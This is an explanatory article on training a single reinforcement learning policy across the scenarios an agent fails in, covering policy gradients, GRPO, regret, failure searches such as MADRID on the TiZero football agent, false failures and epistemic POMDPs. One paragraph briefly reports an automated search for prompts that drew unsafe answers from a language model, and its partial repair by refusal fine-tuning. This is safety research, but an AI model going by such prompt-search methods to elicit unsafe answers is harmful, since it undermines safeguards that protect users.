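# Training one reinforcement learning policy to handle the scenarios an agent fails in

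## The problem of one policy for many scenarios

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts its behaviour so that later attempts earn more. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. The agent often does well on average but still fails in particular situations. Further training on one of those situations will often fix that failure, but it is harder to train a single agent to handle all of them.

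Lee, Heo and Yang (2026) encountered this problem in *UniDex-ViTac*, where a simulated robot hand had to pick up ten household objects, such as a mug and a power drill. The hand succeeded if it lifted the object at least 20 cm and held it for three seconds. Ten separate policies, each trained on one object for 1,000 updates, succeeded in 94.3% of trials on average, with 500 trials per object. The lowest success rate was 76.0%, for a pudding box. A single policy trained on all ten objects reached only 56.0%, although it had the same inputs, reward and network design and the same total of 10,000 updates. The gap of 38 points is approximate because the 56.0% was measured at the end of training and the 94.3% in a final evaluation, but this difference in measurement is unlikely to account for most of the gap.

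### Basic terms

A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. In current work, it is nearly always a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes the policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the task g and the history h of observations and actions so far. The history matters because a single observation may not reveal which environment the agent is in.

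A *scenario* is one configuration of the environment or one problem to solve, such as one object on the table or one mathematics question. Papers also call this a level, task, context or prompt. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy at a scenario, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards the agent collects during it. Many papers discount this sum, multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, so that early rewards count more. If a rollout receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average return over many rollouts is the *success rate*.

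Each of the ten programs for the robot hand was a *specialist*, a policy trained on one scenario or a narrow group of them. A *generalist* is one policy trained to act in all the scenarios of interest. A policy's *regret* in a scenario is the return of the best possible policy for that scenario minus its own return. If the best possible policy gets through a maze 90% of the time and the current one 60%, the regret is 30 percentage points.

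### How a policy learns from its rollouts

Training changes the weights of the network. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the expected return J fastest. To estimate it, the training program runs the current policy for a batch of rollouts, works out which actions led to more return than usual, and makes those actions more probable and the others less so:

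∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here E is the average over rollouts, and ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the change of weights that makes action aₜ more likely. The *advantage* Aₜ is the return that followed the action minus the return the policy usually gets from that point. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Training on rollouts from the current policy is called *on-policy training*. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Lee and colleagues used for their specialists, is an on-policy method that also limits how far one update can move the policy.

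The awkward quantity is "the return the policy usually gets". In robotics and games a second network commonly learns to predict it. For language models a cheaper device has become popular: the model answers the same prompt several times, and the mean reward of that group serves as the baseline. With G answers and rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of five answers to a mathematics problem, three correct and two wrong. The mean reward is 0.6, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.4 and each wrong one −0.6. Comparing each answer with the mean of the other four instead gives +0.5 and −0.75. These are the same advantages multiplied by 5/4, so the choice between these two baselines affects only the size of the gradient step.

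Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives this standard deviation as √(k(G−k))/G for k correct answers out of G. In the example it is 0.49, and the advantages grow to about +0.82 and −1.22. A variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division because, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the standard deviation is small for a prompt that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, and dividing by a small number can make the gradients unstable. When one policy trains on many scenarios, the division also changes how much weight each scenario carries.

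With several scenarios, the gradient of the average return is the average of the scenarios' gradients, and they all act on the same weights. An update that raises the average return can therefore make the policy worse at one scenario, which is the simplest form of *interference*. When learning on one scenario improves another, it is called *transfer*. Under the group-relative formula, the model also learns nothing from a prompt if all its answers are wrong, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

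### Three claims about solving a scenario

Discussions of failures often run together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Some policy solves this scenario.
2. A policy trained on this scenario alone solves it.
3. One policy solves this scenario together with all the others.

A scenario may have no solution, in which case no amount of training helps. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) showed in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that a program rewarded for making mazes hard for an agent has an incentive to put the goal where no path reaches it.

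More often a solution exists and training misses it. The standard test bed for this is Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. *PaCo* (2022) introduces a method for training one policy on many tasks and tests it on ten of these, with randomly placed goals. It also gives results for specialists, separate policies each trained on one task with soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm. Their average success rate was about 95% after five million steps per task, but only 61.9% after two million. A specialist's failure is therefore weak evidence that its scenario has no solution, since it may only have needed longer training. Comparisons between specialists and generalists also depend on how long the specialists trained. One policy trained on all ten tasks with soft actor-critic reached 62.9%, which is far below the specialists'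 final result but close to their result after two million steps.

An agent that can learn each scenario separately may still fail to learn them all with one policy. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) designed its rewards so that existing algorithms could learn each task individually, but found that joint training struggled "even with as few as ten distinct training tasks". Soft actor-critic averaged 68.3% success on the ten-task set and PPO 30.5%; on all 50 tasks, they averaged 38.5% and 35.4%. Later methods did better on the ten-task set. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) re-ran three network designs made for multi-task learning and measured success rates between 73.6% and 84.9%, under the more favourable of the benchmark's two reward designs.

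A single policy can learn all 50 Meta-World tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes a network of 79 million parameters that learned from the recorded trajectories of 50 single-task experts (a form of *distillation*) and succeeded 96.6% of the time across all the tasks. The low scores of joint training on this benchmark are therefore not evidence that the tasks are incompatible.

Finding a shared policy can take a very large number of queries even under very favourable conditions. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) constructs families of environments that differ only slightly in their rewards. A learner can solve each environment efficiently on its own, and one shared policy is optimal in all of them from the starting state. The paper proves that any algorithm may still need on the order of min(|A|ᴴ, 2ᵈ) queries to come close to the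 best simple policy on average, where |A| is the number of actions, H the number of steps and d the number of features that describe a state and action. The proof uses a branching tree of action sequences, in which the small differences in reward are enough to hide the shared optimal policy.

This is a worst case, and practical problems may be much easier. Malik and colleagues also proved that the amount of training needed grows only polynomially if the shared policy is near-optimal from every state, including those it would never visit, and the environments respond to actions in the same deterministic way. Their lower bound means that even if each scenario is easy and a common solution exists, joint training won't necessarily find it.

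A generalist policy does not always need specialists that succeed first. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) compared robot-navigation policies trained on single types of map with one trained on all types. The combined policy did better on mazes than the maze specialist, scoring 76.7%. Training on the other types of map apparently helped it with mazes.

### Average, worst case and regret

When no candidate policy is perfect in every scenario, the choice among them depends on the aim. The table compares three invented policies for a navigating robot in three scenarios. Its top row gives the best success rate any policy could reach in each scenario.

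| | Open room | Corridor | Maze | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 100% | 90% | 30% | | | |
| Policy A | 100% | 60% | 20% | **60%** | 20% | 30 points |
| Policy B | 50% | 40% | 30% | 40% | **30%** | 50 points |
| Policy C | 80% | 70% | 15% | 55% | 15% | **20 points** |

Policy A has the best average, B has the best worst case, and C has the smallest worst-case regret. C ranks second on average but last on the worst case.

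B wins because of the maze, where even the ideal policy fails 70% of the time. It gains a few extra successes there but loses half the attempts in the open room. If a maze with no way out were added, every policy would have a worst case of zero, and the worst-case criterion could no longer distinguish between them. Regret would be unaffected, because no policy does worse than the best one in an impossible maze.

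The average has a different weakness, which Dennis and colleagues illustrate with five environments and scores from 0 to 100. One policy scores 75 in all five, which counts as success. Each of five rivals scores 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining one, so the rivals have the higher average, 80. Worst-case regret favours the steady policy, whose regret is at most 25, compared with 100 for each rival. Dennis and colleagues also prove a general result. If the gap between success and failure is larger than the variation within either, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimising worst-case regret always selects a policy that does so.

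A practical drawback of regret is that computing it requires knowing the best achievable return. Dennis and colleagues estimate regret by training a second agent in the same environments and subtracting the first agent's return from the second's, so a weak second agent makes the first look better than it is. Some regret may also be impossible to eliminate, because the agent is compared with the best policy for each scenario separately and may be unable to tell two scenarios apart.

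Most published results are nevertheless averages. Yu and colleagues define the multi-task objective as the expected return averaged over tasks, and Zhu averages it over environments and tasks. An average is a poor summary for someone who starts from a list of failures, because a 90% success rate over ten scenarios can mean 90% in each, or complete failure in one and success in the other nine. In language-model training, *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) argues for improving the worst task without sacrificing overall performance, and notes that typical pipelines still optimise reasoning tasks largely in isolation.

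### Why people want one policy

Keeping ten working specialists instead of training one policy requires a selector that recognises the scenario and picks the right specialist, and the selector can make mistakes. The specialists trained by Lee and colleagues also relied on information that only a simulator supplies, such as the exact position of the object. The generalist that the team eventually put on a real robot was trained on the specialists' recorded successes. It used a depth camera, joint positions and touch, and did not need to be given the object's identity.

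A shared policy can also need less training than separate policies. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large pre-trained robot policy that already succeeds about 30% of the time. In one comparison, it keeps that policy fixed and trains a second network to choose among the actions the policy proposes. One run over 16 tasks used 2.9 times fewer gradient steps than 16 separate runs for a similar improvement, though the single-task experts stayed slightly ahead on their own tasks. This result contrasts with the ten-object case, but it depends on a starting policy that can already do part of the job. *AlphaNIST* (2026) provides another contrast by training one policy for threading, gear meshing and insertion with ordinary PPO and no specialists, helped by a success-or-failure reward that is the same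 for all three tasks.

The strongest reason to train one policy instead of several specialists is that the agent may face a scenario nobody listed. Dennis and colleagues point out that enumerating every relevant edge case may be "impractical or impossible", and specialists can do very badly in scenarios they weren't trained on. In *Beyond Specialization*, a policy trained only on sparse maps drove straight for the goal and collided in 96.7% of maze runs, while the policy trained on all map types had the best mean success rate, 91.5%. A general policy can, however, perform somewhat worse than a specialist in the specialist's own scenario. In drone racing, *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) found that policies trained on a single track effectively memorise one trajectory, and that the generalist flew 14.52% slower than these policies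 did on their own tracks.

The order of the work matters because an early mistake can waste everything done after it. Engineers first have to find the scenarios in which the agent fails, then check that a single policy could solve them all. If it could and joint training still stalls, the remedy depends on the cause. The agent may need to learn skills that transfer between scenarios, or it may need help reaching a first success in scenarios where it never receives a reward. Sometimes choosing better training scenarios is enough, and sometimes it is easier to train specialist policies and merge them. Engineers then have to test the finished policy on failure scenarios that were not used in its training.

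## Finding the scenarios an agent fails in

Engineers have to decide what counts as a failure before collecting any. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum*, Song and Schneider (2022) say a policy fails a scenario if it does not reach the goal before exhausting a resource budget set by the user. Their examples include a walking robot that falls before reaching its target and a robot arm that runs out of time with too little reward. They judge a policy by the share of test scenarios it passes, regardless of its return.

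Average return can hide failures. Song and Schneider tested policies on a simulated lunar lander whose engines may lose part of their thrust in mid-flight. Policies from two training methods earned nearly the same average return, 272.3 and 272.8, but the first failed in 4.33% of the test scenarios and the second in 0.64%.

The simplest way to find failures is to run the policy on randomly generated scenarios and keep the ones it fails. This works well while the policy is poor. At a failure rate of 0.64%, however, finding one failure takes about 156 rollouts, and most of the failures found are of the more common kinds. A directed search tries to find rarer ones by varying bad scenarios it has already found.

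### Searching for a football agent's mistakes

The best-documented search of this kind examined TiZero, a football program. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023, *TiZero*) used self-play and an adaptive curriculum, without human demonstrations, to train it to play the full eleven-a-side game in the simulator Google Research Football. Training took 45 days on a large distributed system. TiZero raised win rates by over 30% compared with earlier systems.

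Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, then looked for situations in which TiZero errs. Their method, MADRID, treats a starting position as the scenario: the coordinates of the ball and of the 20 outfield players. It divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts. It also uses 51 reference policies for comparison, made up of 48 versions of TiZero saved in the course of its training and three simple bots that come with the simulator. An archive has one slot for each pairing of a cell with a reference policy, 8,160 in all. The search runs as follows:

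1. Put randomly generated positions into some of the slots.
2. Pick a stored position together with its reference policy, and shift the players and the ball by small random amounts. This is the *mutation*.
3. From the new position, let the reference policy play against TiZero, and let TiZero play against a copy of itself. Each game lasts at most 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match, and stops at the first goal. A goal scored counts 1, a goal conceded −1 and no goal 0.
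4. Repeat the games four times and subtract TiZero's average score from the reference policy's. The difference is the estimated regret.
5. Find the slot for the new position. Store the position there if the slot is empty or if its present occupant has a lower regret.

In symbols, the estimate for reference policy π_R and target policy π_T is

regret ≈ V(π_R, π_T) − V(π_T, π_T)

where V(A, B) is the average score of A when it plays against B from that position. Steps 2 to 5 repeat 5,000 times. Each slot keeps its own worst case, so the archive ends up with failures from all over the pitch instead of many near-copies of a single one. Researchers call this family of methods *quality-diversity search*. It only needs to run the policies, whereas the adversaries that beat Go programs had to learn to exploit their target.

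Reusing earlier finds improved the search. A version that kept the archive but drew every new position from scratch did about as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind. On random positions the average regret was slightly below zero, which means that TiZero was better than the reference policies in ordinary situations.

In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference policy scored against TiZero within the 128 steps about 70% of the time. The search selected positions where TiZero plays badly, so these figures do not indicate how often it goes wrong in a normal match.

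The individual failures are more informative than the percentages. TiZero often passed to a team-mate who was clearly offside, which gave the opponents a free kick. From the same position, the reference policy kept the ball, ran at the goal and scored. In other positions, TiZero's players shot into their own goal under no pressure, while reference policies launched a counterattack from the same positions. TiZero's players also sprinted all the time and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them. In one example, an opponent walked the ball past three of its defenders and scored.

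Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining TiZero on these positions to future work, and Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), which includes the football study, does not report any retraining either. In the thesis, Samvelyan did retrain a language model, Meta's Llama 2-chat 7B, after using a similar search to find prompts that draw out unsafe answers. He fine-tuned it on 1,200 of these prompts, each paired with a safe refusal. On 300 prompts held back from training, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new search against the fine-tuned model still reached a rate of 39%, so the model remained vulnerable to prompts that the first searches had not produced. Because the training was supervised and taught only refusal, the result is weak evidence on whether a football policy could unlearn its varied mistakes without getting worse elsewhere.

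### Why regret is a better filter than low reward

MADRID searches for positions with high regret, the reference policy's score minus TiZero's, rather than positions where TiZero's score is lowest. Searching for the lowest score would collect many positions in which an opponent has the ball in front of an open goal and any team would concede. Regret excludes these, just as it excludes a maze with no way out, because TiZero and the reference policy both score −1 and the difference is zero. If TiZero never scores a goal from a position but the reference policy does in three games out of four, the regret is 0.75. TiZero's score is higher there than in the open-goal position, even though only the position with regret contains a mistake to correct.

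The comparison also gives evidence that a scenario is solvable, because some policy has already done better in it. This supports only the first of the three claims about solving a scenario, that some policy can solve it.

Estimated regret can miss failures because it depends on how good the reference policies are. If all 51 handle a position as badly as TiZero does, the estimate won't show the failure. Samvelyan and colleagues found larger regrets when the reference policies were versions of TiZero from late in its training rather than early ones, so better reference policies would probably have uncovered more failures.

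Song and Schneider's pass-or-fail rule needs no reference policy and would catch the mistakes that all 51 share. But it cannot distinguish a hard scenario from an impossible one, so an engineer who uses it has to check solvability another way.

A stricter filter keeps a scenario only if the agent sometimes succeeds there. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this filter to robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. The search varies 25 numbers that describe a simulated scene, such as object positions, lighting and camera angle. If a change would make the instruction false, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it should stand next to, the program makes the smallest correction to the scene that makes the instruction true again. The policy then attempts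 each scene four times. A scene gets a high score if the policy fails three of the four attempts, but zero if it fails all four.

Zhao and colleagues made this choice because they fine-tune the policy on its own successful attempts, so a scene without a success gives it nothing to imitate. The fine-tuned policies did better than the originals in unfamiliar difficult scenes. The filter guarantees that every training scene is solvable, but it also leaves out the scenes that the policy can't yet solve at all, which may be where an engineer most wants it to improve.

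### False failures

All these methods evaluate a scenario with only a handful of rollouts, so a good policy can fail all of them by chance. If an agent solves a scenario 80% of the time, it fails four attempts in a row with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. A search that tries 10,000 such scenarios four times each will report about 16 complete failures, all in scenarios the agent usually solves. The table gives the expected number of these false reports for other success rates and numbers of attempts.

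| True success rate | No success in 4 attempts | No success in 8 | No success in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 0.03 | about 0 |
| 50% | 625 | 39 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 4,096 | 1,678 | 281 |
| 5% | 8,145 | 6,634 | 4,401 |

The harm done by 16 false reports depends on how many real ones the search finds. They hardly matter among 1,000 real failures, but if the search finds only 20 real failures, 16 of the 36 reports are false, and an engineer may spend days looking for the cause of a problem that doesn't exist.

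The remedy is to test every reported failure again. Four new attempts at each of the 16 scenarios add 64 rollouts to the 40,000 already run and leave 0.03 false failures on average. The second test must exclude the original attempts, because their bad results put the scenarios on the list.

Noise can also remove scenarios that belong in the training set. The search that Zhao and colleagues use scores a scenario as worthless if the policy fails all four attempts at it, which has a 41% chance of happening even when the policy solves the scenario 20% of the time.

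Regret estimates have the same problem. If two equally good policies each score from a certain position half the time and never concede, the estimated regret after four games each will be 0.5 or more about 14% of the time, although the true regret is zero. A search that keeps the highest estimate in each slot tends to keep these overestimates. MADRID's regret figures are therefore probably somewhat too high, and the 90% may be as well. Replaying the stored positions in new games would remove this bias. The bias is unlikely to explain the offside passes and own goals, which are visible errors in play.

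### When a language model fails

For a language model, the scenario is a prompt, and a common definition of failure is that none of k sampled answers is correct. The probability that at least one is correct is called *pass@k*. *POPE* (2026), which trains models on hard problems by showing them the beginning of a written solution, estimates pass@16 from 64 answers per problem.

The additional answers make the estimate more stable. If c of the 64 answers are correct, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of 16 that contain at least one correct answer:

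pass@16 ≈ 1 − C(64 − c, 16) / C(64, 16)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A single correct answer among the 64 gives 16/64, or 25%.

Zero successes in k attempts is a natural definition of failure for reinforcement learning, because group-relative methods get no gradient from a group of answers that are all wrong. But whether a problem meets this definition depends on k as well as on the policy. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing all 8 of 8 attempts but only about a 4% chance of failing all 64 of 64, so two teams that use the same model with different values of k will list different failures.

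A problem can also look impossibly hard because the limit on answer length is too low. Developers set this limit in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words; *POPE* allows about 32,000. An attempt that reaches the limit before giving a final answer normally counts as wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time when it has enough tokens, but always needs at least 10,000. With a limit of 8,000 it fails every time, and raising the number of attempts from 16 to 64 doesn't help.

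Engineers can easily check for this by counting how many of the wrong answers hit the limit and running those prompts again with a higher one. If the finished product will have the same short limit, the failure is real, but the model has to learn to write shorter solutions, which is a different task from learning the mathematics. Time limits in games and robotics have the same effect. MADRID stops after 128 steps, so an attack that would have scored on step 150 counts as no goal.

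### Grouping failures by cause

Hundreds of failures may have only a few causes, and knowing them helps in choosing what to train on. MADRID's archive sorts positions by where the ball is, which reveals little about why TiZero makes mistakes. Samvelyan and colleagues watched the worst cases and described eleven kinds of mistake by hand.

Watching an agent does not always reveal the scenarios it fails in. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) compared two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. They trained agent A only on mazes where the reward was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. They trained agent B on all four combinations of floor and reward position. In mazes like the ones agent A trained on, both agents found the reward at least 98% of the time, and an observer could not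 have told them apart.

The researchers then moved the reward without changing the floor. Agent B still found it 99.6% of the time, while agent A's success rate fell to about half. When they changed the floor and left the reward alone, agent A followed the floor. So its failures on the left and on the right have a single cause, and training on mazes that break the link between floor and reward should address both. Déletang and colleagues caution that finding the misleading feature can be much harder than showing that one exists, though their maze had only one obvious candidate.

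*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this diagnosis for robots by dividing failures into two types. The robot plans with a learned model that predicts how a skill, such as pushing or placing, will change the relations between objects, for example whether a cup will be inside a box. When the result differs from the prediction, the robot rebuilds the scene in a simulator and repeats the skill there. If the simulated result matches the real one, the learned model is at fault, and more simulated data can correct it. If the two results differ, the failure comes from a gap between the simulator and the real world, which the method does not try to fix.

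When the model makes a faulty prediction, the program generates 20 simulated scenes in which the objects stand in the same relations as in the failure. It chooses the actions whose outcomes the model predicts with the least certainty, and fine-tunes the model on the results. In a simulated task of organising a tabletop, success rose from 11% to 86% over 300 trials. Success was only 16% with 2,000 added examples that did not target the failure, and 24% when the robot replanned after each failure.

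This is strong evidence that a few well-chosen examples can help more than many general ones. However, the trained component is a predictive model inside a planner, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning may not benefit as much. The two types also leave out some causes, such as worn hardware or a person disturbing the scene. On the real robot, the success rate was around 80%, and it fell when Huang and colleagues added heavy noise to the sensor data.

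A robot can also fail because of something it did several steps earlier. In *ReTrace*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a robot arm controlled by general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In one task the robot had to pick up a plug, turn it and push it into a socket. It grasped, lifted and turned the plug without difficulty. But the angle of the grasp left the robot's wrist camera lower than the prongs, where the camera risked a collision during insertion, and adjusting the final movement would not have helped.

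After each attempt, a second copy of the model reviews the recording, looks for the earliest decision that could explain the failure, and proposes a specific correction. For the plug, it suggested tilting the gripper by 0.5 radians before the grasp. This helped but wasn't enough, so it increased the tilt to 0.9 radians, and the third attempt succeeded. The system saves successful corrections as written advice for later attempts and never changes the model's weights. With this advice, GPT-6 Astra on its low reasoning setting went from 0% to 100% at pouring a ball from a scoop and from 0% to 80% at inserting the plug, with ten trials per task.

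Tracing the cause of a failure helped less than keeping and adjusting partly successful corrections. Yu and colleagues also tested a version that reviewed its attempts without looking for earlier causes, and it succeeded within five attempts in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the search for causes raised this to 13, and then keeping and adjusting partly successful corrections raised it to 18.

In the plug example, the training scenario has to begin before the grasp. If engineers saved only the moment before the collision, the robot would already be holding the plug badly, and some of those scenarios may have no solution.

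### Which failures to train on

A list of real, solvable failures can still make a poor training set. Song and Schneider showed this with a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross stairs, pits and walls. After ordinary training, the walker failed 10.2% of test courses. When they trained it only on randomly generated courses that it currently failed, the failure rate rose to 24.5%.

Their method also trains only on current failures, but it produces them with a genetic algorithm, which cuts sections out of failed courses and splices them into new ones. The failure rate fell to 3.96%. The new courses resemble one another because they share obstacles, and Song and Schneider suggest that a skill learned on one course carries over more easily to a similar one. Similarity alone is not enough, since training on a single failed course at a time gave the worst result, 33.3%. These figures come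 from only three training runs per method, but the differences are large. The findings are consistent with *Fail2Progress*, where the useful data were varied scenes built around one failure.

The trained walkers still failed on some courses. When Song and Schneider trained a new agent from scratch on one of them, it learned to solve that course. But they struggled to find one policy that solved all of these courses, whichever random seed they started from.

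## Checking whether one policy can solve all the scenarios

A single policy can't solve two scenarios that look the same to the agent but need different actions, even if each is easy to solve on its own. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with a pair of T-shaped mazes, in which the agent walks to the junction and turns left or right. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, and the agent can't tell which maze it is in before it turns. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for taking the wrong arm.

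A specialist for either maze always gets the best possible return, which is 1. If a shared policy turns left with probability p, its average return is 2p − 1 in the maze with the goal on the left and 1 − 2p in the other. Its regret is therefore 2(1 − p) in the left-hand maze and 2p in the right-hand one.

| Shared policy | Regret, goal on the left | Regret, goal on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 2 |
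| Left 75% of the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Coin flip | 1 | 1 |
| Always right | 2 | 0 |

The two regrets add up to 2 whatever p is, so training can only move regret from one maze to the other. The coin flip has the lowest worst-case regret, which is 1. This is *irreducible regret*, and neither a larger network nor longer training will lower it. But if nine mazes in ten have the goal on the left, always turning left is better on average, earning 0.8 while the coin flip earns 0.

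A search for high-regret scenarios will report these mazes as failures. Suppose one reference policy always turns left and another always turns right. Compared with them, an agent that flips a coin has a regret of 1 in each maze, although it has nothing left to learn. Beukman and colleagues also built a game with 64 levers in which the right lever gives a reward of 10, every other lever gives −10, and the agent can't tell which is right. It can only guess, so its average reward is −9.7 and its regret is 19.7. This game would rank near the top of a list sorted by regret, and training that selects scenarios by regret can stall on it.

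Beukman and colleagues designed these examples to show the problem. They note that it has not been major in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy could do well in every level. Engineers should therefore check that the scenarios conflict before blaming a failure on it.

### Cues and chances to look

One policy can be optimal in every scenario if the same action is best in any two scenarios that have given the agent the same history of observations and actions. The identical T-mazes break this condition at the junction. If the floor were red only in the maze with the goal on the left, the histories would differ from the start, and a policy that turns left on red and right otherwise would have no regret in either maze. Beukman and colleagues confirmed this in a one-step game. Regret fell to zero in every level when each had its own first observation, but some regret remained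 when pairs of levels shared an observation.

The cue has to reach the policy's input. A simulator may record where the goal is, but this doesn't help if the network receives only a picture that doesn't show the goal. In that case, adding a sensor or an input that provides the goal's location can fix failures that further training can't.

The agent may also be able to get this information. Suppose it can see the goal through a window before the junction, and walking to the window reduces its reward by 0.1. A policy that looks first and then turns the right way earns 0.9 in both mazes, so its regret falls from 1 to 0.1. Looking is worthwhile as long as it reduces the reward by less than 1. If the goal is out of sight again at the junction, the policy needs memory to use this information. Neither specialist would go to the window, because each already turns the right way, so neither demonstrates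 the shared policy's most useful action.

A second attempt at the same maze has a similar effect. An agent that remembers how its first attempt ended earns an average of 0 on the first attempt and 1 on the second, while an agent without memory averages 0 on both.

### Uncertainty that comes from limited training

An agent that sees everything can still be unsure which environment it is in. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the habitat windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a picture of a hand-drawn map that clearly marks the otter enclosure. With a limited set of training zoos, the robot can learn to read all their maps perfectly. Following the map is then the best strategy in every training zoo, so ordinary training teaches the robot to do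 that.

In a new zoo the robot may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking works better there, even though it worked worse in every training zoo. Although the map contains the answer, several ways of reading maps fit the training zoos equally well and give different answers for the new one, so the robot cannot tell which of several possible environments it is in.

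Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment whose state the agent cannot fully observe, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Each episode starts with a random draw of one environment M from all those that fit the training data D, with likelier ones drawn more often. The agent does not learn which one it got. Ghosh and colleagues prove that

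expected return on new scenarios = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

where J_M(π) is the return of policy π in environment M. This holds if the probabilities assigned to the environments before training were right. The best policy for new scenarios is therefore the one with the highest average over all the environments the data allow, which may differ from the best policy for the training scenarios.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of clothing with ten possible labels. The agent guesses a picture's label, and a correct guess ends the episode. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent guesses again for the same picture, up to 20 times. After training on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a common algorithm that learns the value of each action, the agent gave a new picture the same label at every step, so if its first guess was wrong, all the others were too. They compared it with an agent that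 guessed at random after a first mistake and with one that never repeated a label. All three did equally well in training, but the two that changed their guess did better on new pictures.

To work out the size of the effect, suppose the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures. The table gives the average cost per picture for different ways of continuing after a mistake.

| After a wrong first guess | Average cost per picture |
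|---|---|
| Repeat the same label | 2.0 |
| Guess at random among all ten labels | 0.88 |
| Rule out tried labels, in the worst possible order | 0.9 |
| Rule out tried labels, in random order | 0.5 |

Repeating the same label loses 20 points on a tenth of the pictures. Ruling labels out loses at most 9, because after nine wrong guesses the tenth label must be right. On training pictures that the agent has memorised, all four lose no points, so the training reward doesn't favour any of them.

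An agent without memory can't rule out labels it has already tried, but it can randomise its guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that, with no time limit, it should guess each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the label is right. If one label has an 80% chance and another 20%, it should guess them two-thirds and one-third of the time, and it will make 0.8 wrong guesses on average. An agent with memory averages only 0.2. An agent without memory that always guesses the likelier label never finishes in a fifth of the cases.

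An action that is optimal in most environments can still be a bad choice for a shared policy. If an action gives a reward of 1 in 99 environments out of 100 and −200 in the last, its average reward is −1.01, and doing nothing would be better. Ghosh and colleagues also construct a case in which the best action for the shared policy is suboptimal in every environment. One action gives 1 in environment A and −2 in B, another gives −2 in A and 1 in B, and waiting gives 0 in both. Each specialist takes the action that gives 1 in its own environment. A generalist that can neither tell the environments apart nor remember its rewards should wait, but it can't learn to do so by imitating any mixture of the specialists' actions.

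### An ensemble that hedges

It is impractical to list every environment that fits the training data. Ghosh and colleagues approximate the list with a small group of policies, in a method called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP):

1. Draw levels at random from the training set, with replacement, to make several overlapping sets.
2. Train one policy on each set with PPO.
3. During training, penalise each policy for differing from the combined policy.
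4. Form the combined policy by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any member gives it, and rescale these so that they add up to 1.

The combined policy commits to one action when its members agree and tries several when they disagree. For example, if one member goes left with probability 0.9 and another goes right with probability 0.8, the combined policy goes left 53% of the time and right 47%.

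The test used Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. LEEP trained four policies on 200 levels of a game, with the same total amount of play as one ordinary PPO policy. On new levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell as training went on and ended below that of a policy that acts at random, while LEEP avoided this decline.

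Four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so having four policies does not fully explain LEEP's advantage. Acting more randomly does not explain it alone either, because the PPO baseline already included a bonus for random behaviour. The evidence comes from only four games, which Ghosh and colleagues picked because earlier work had found a large gap between training and test scores. They call their four-policy version a crude approximation.

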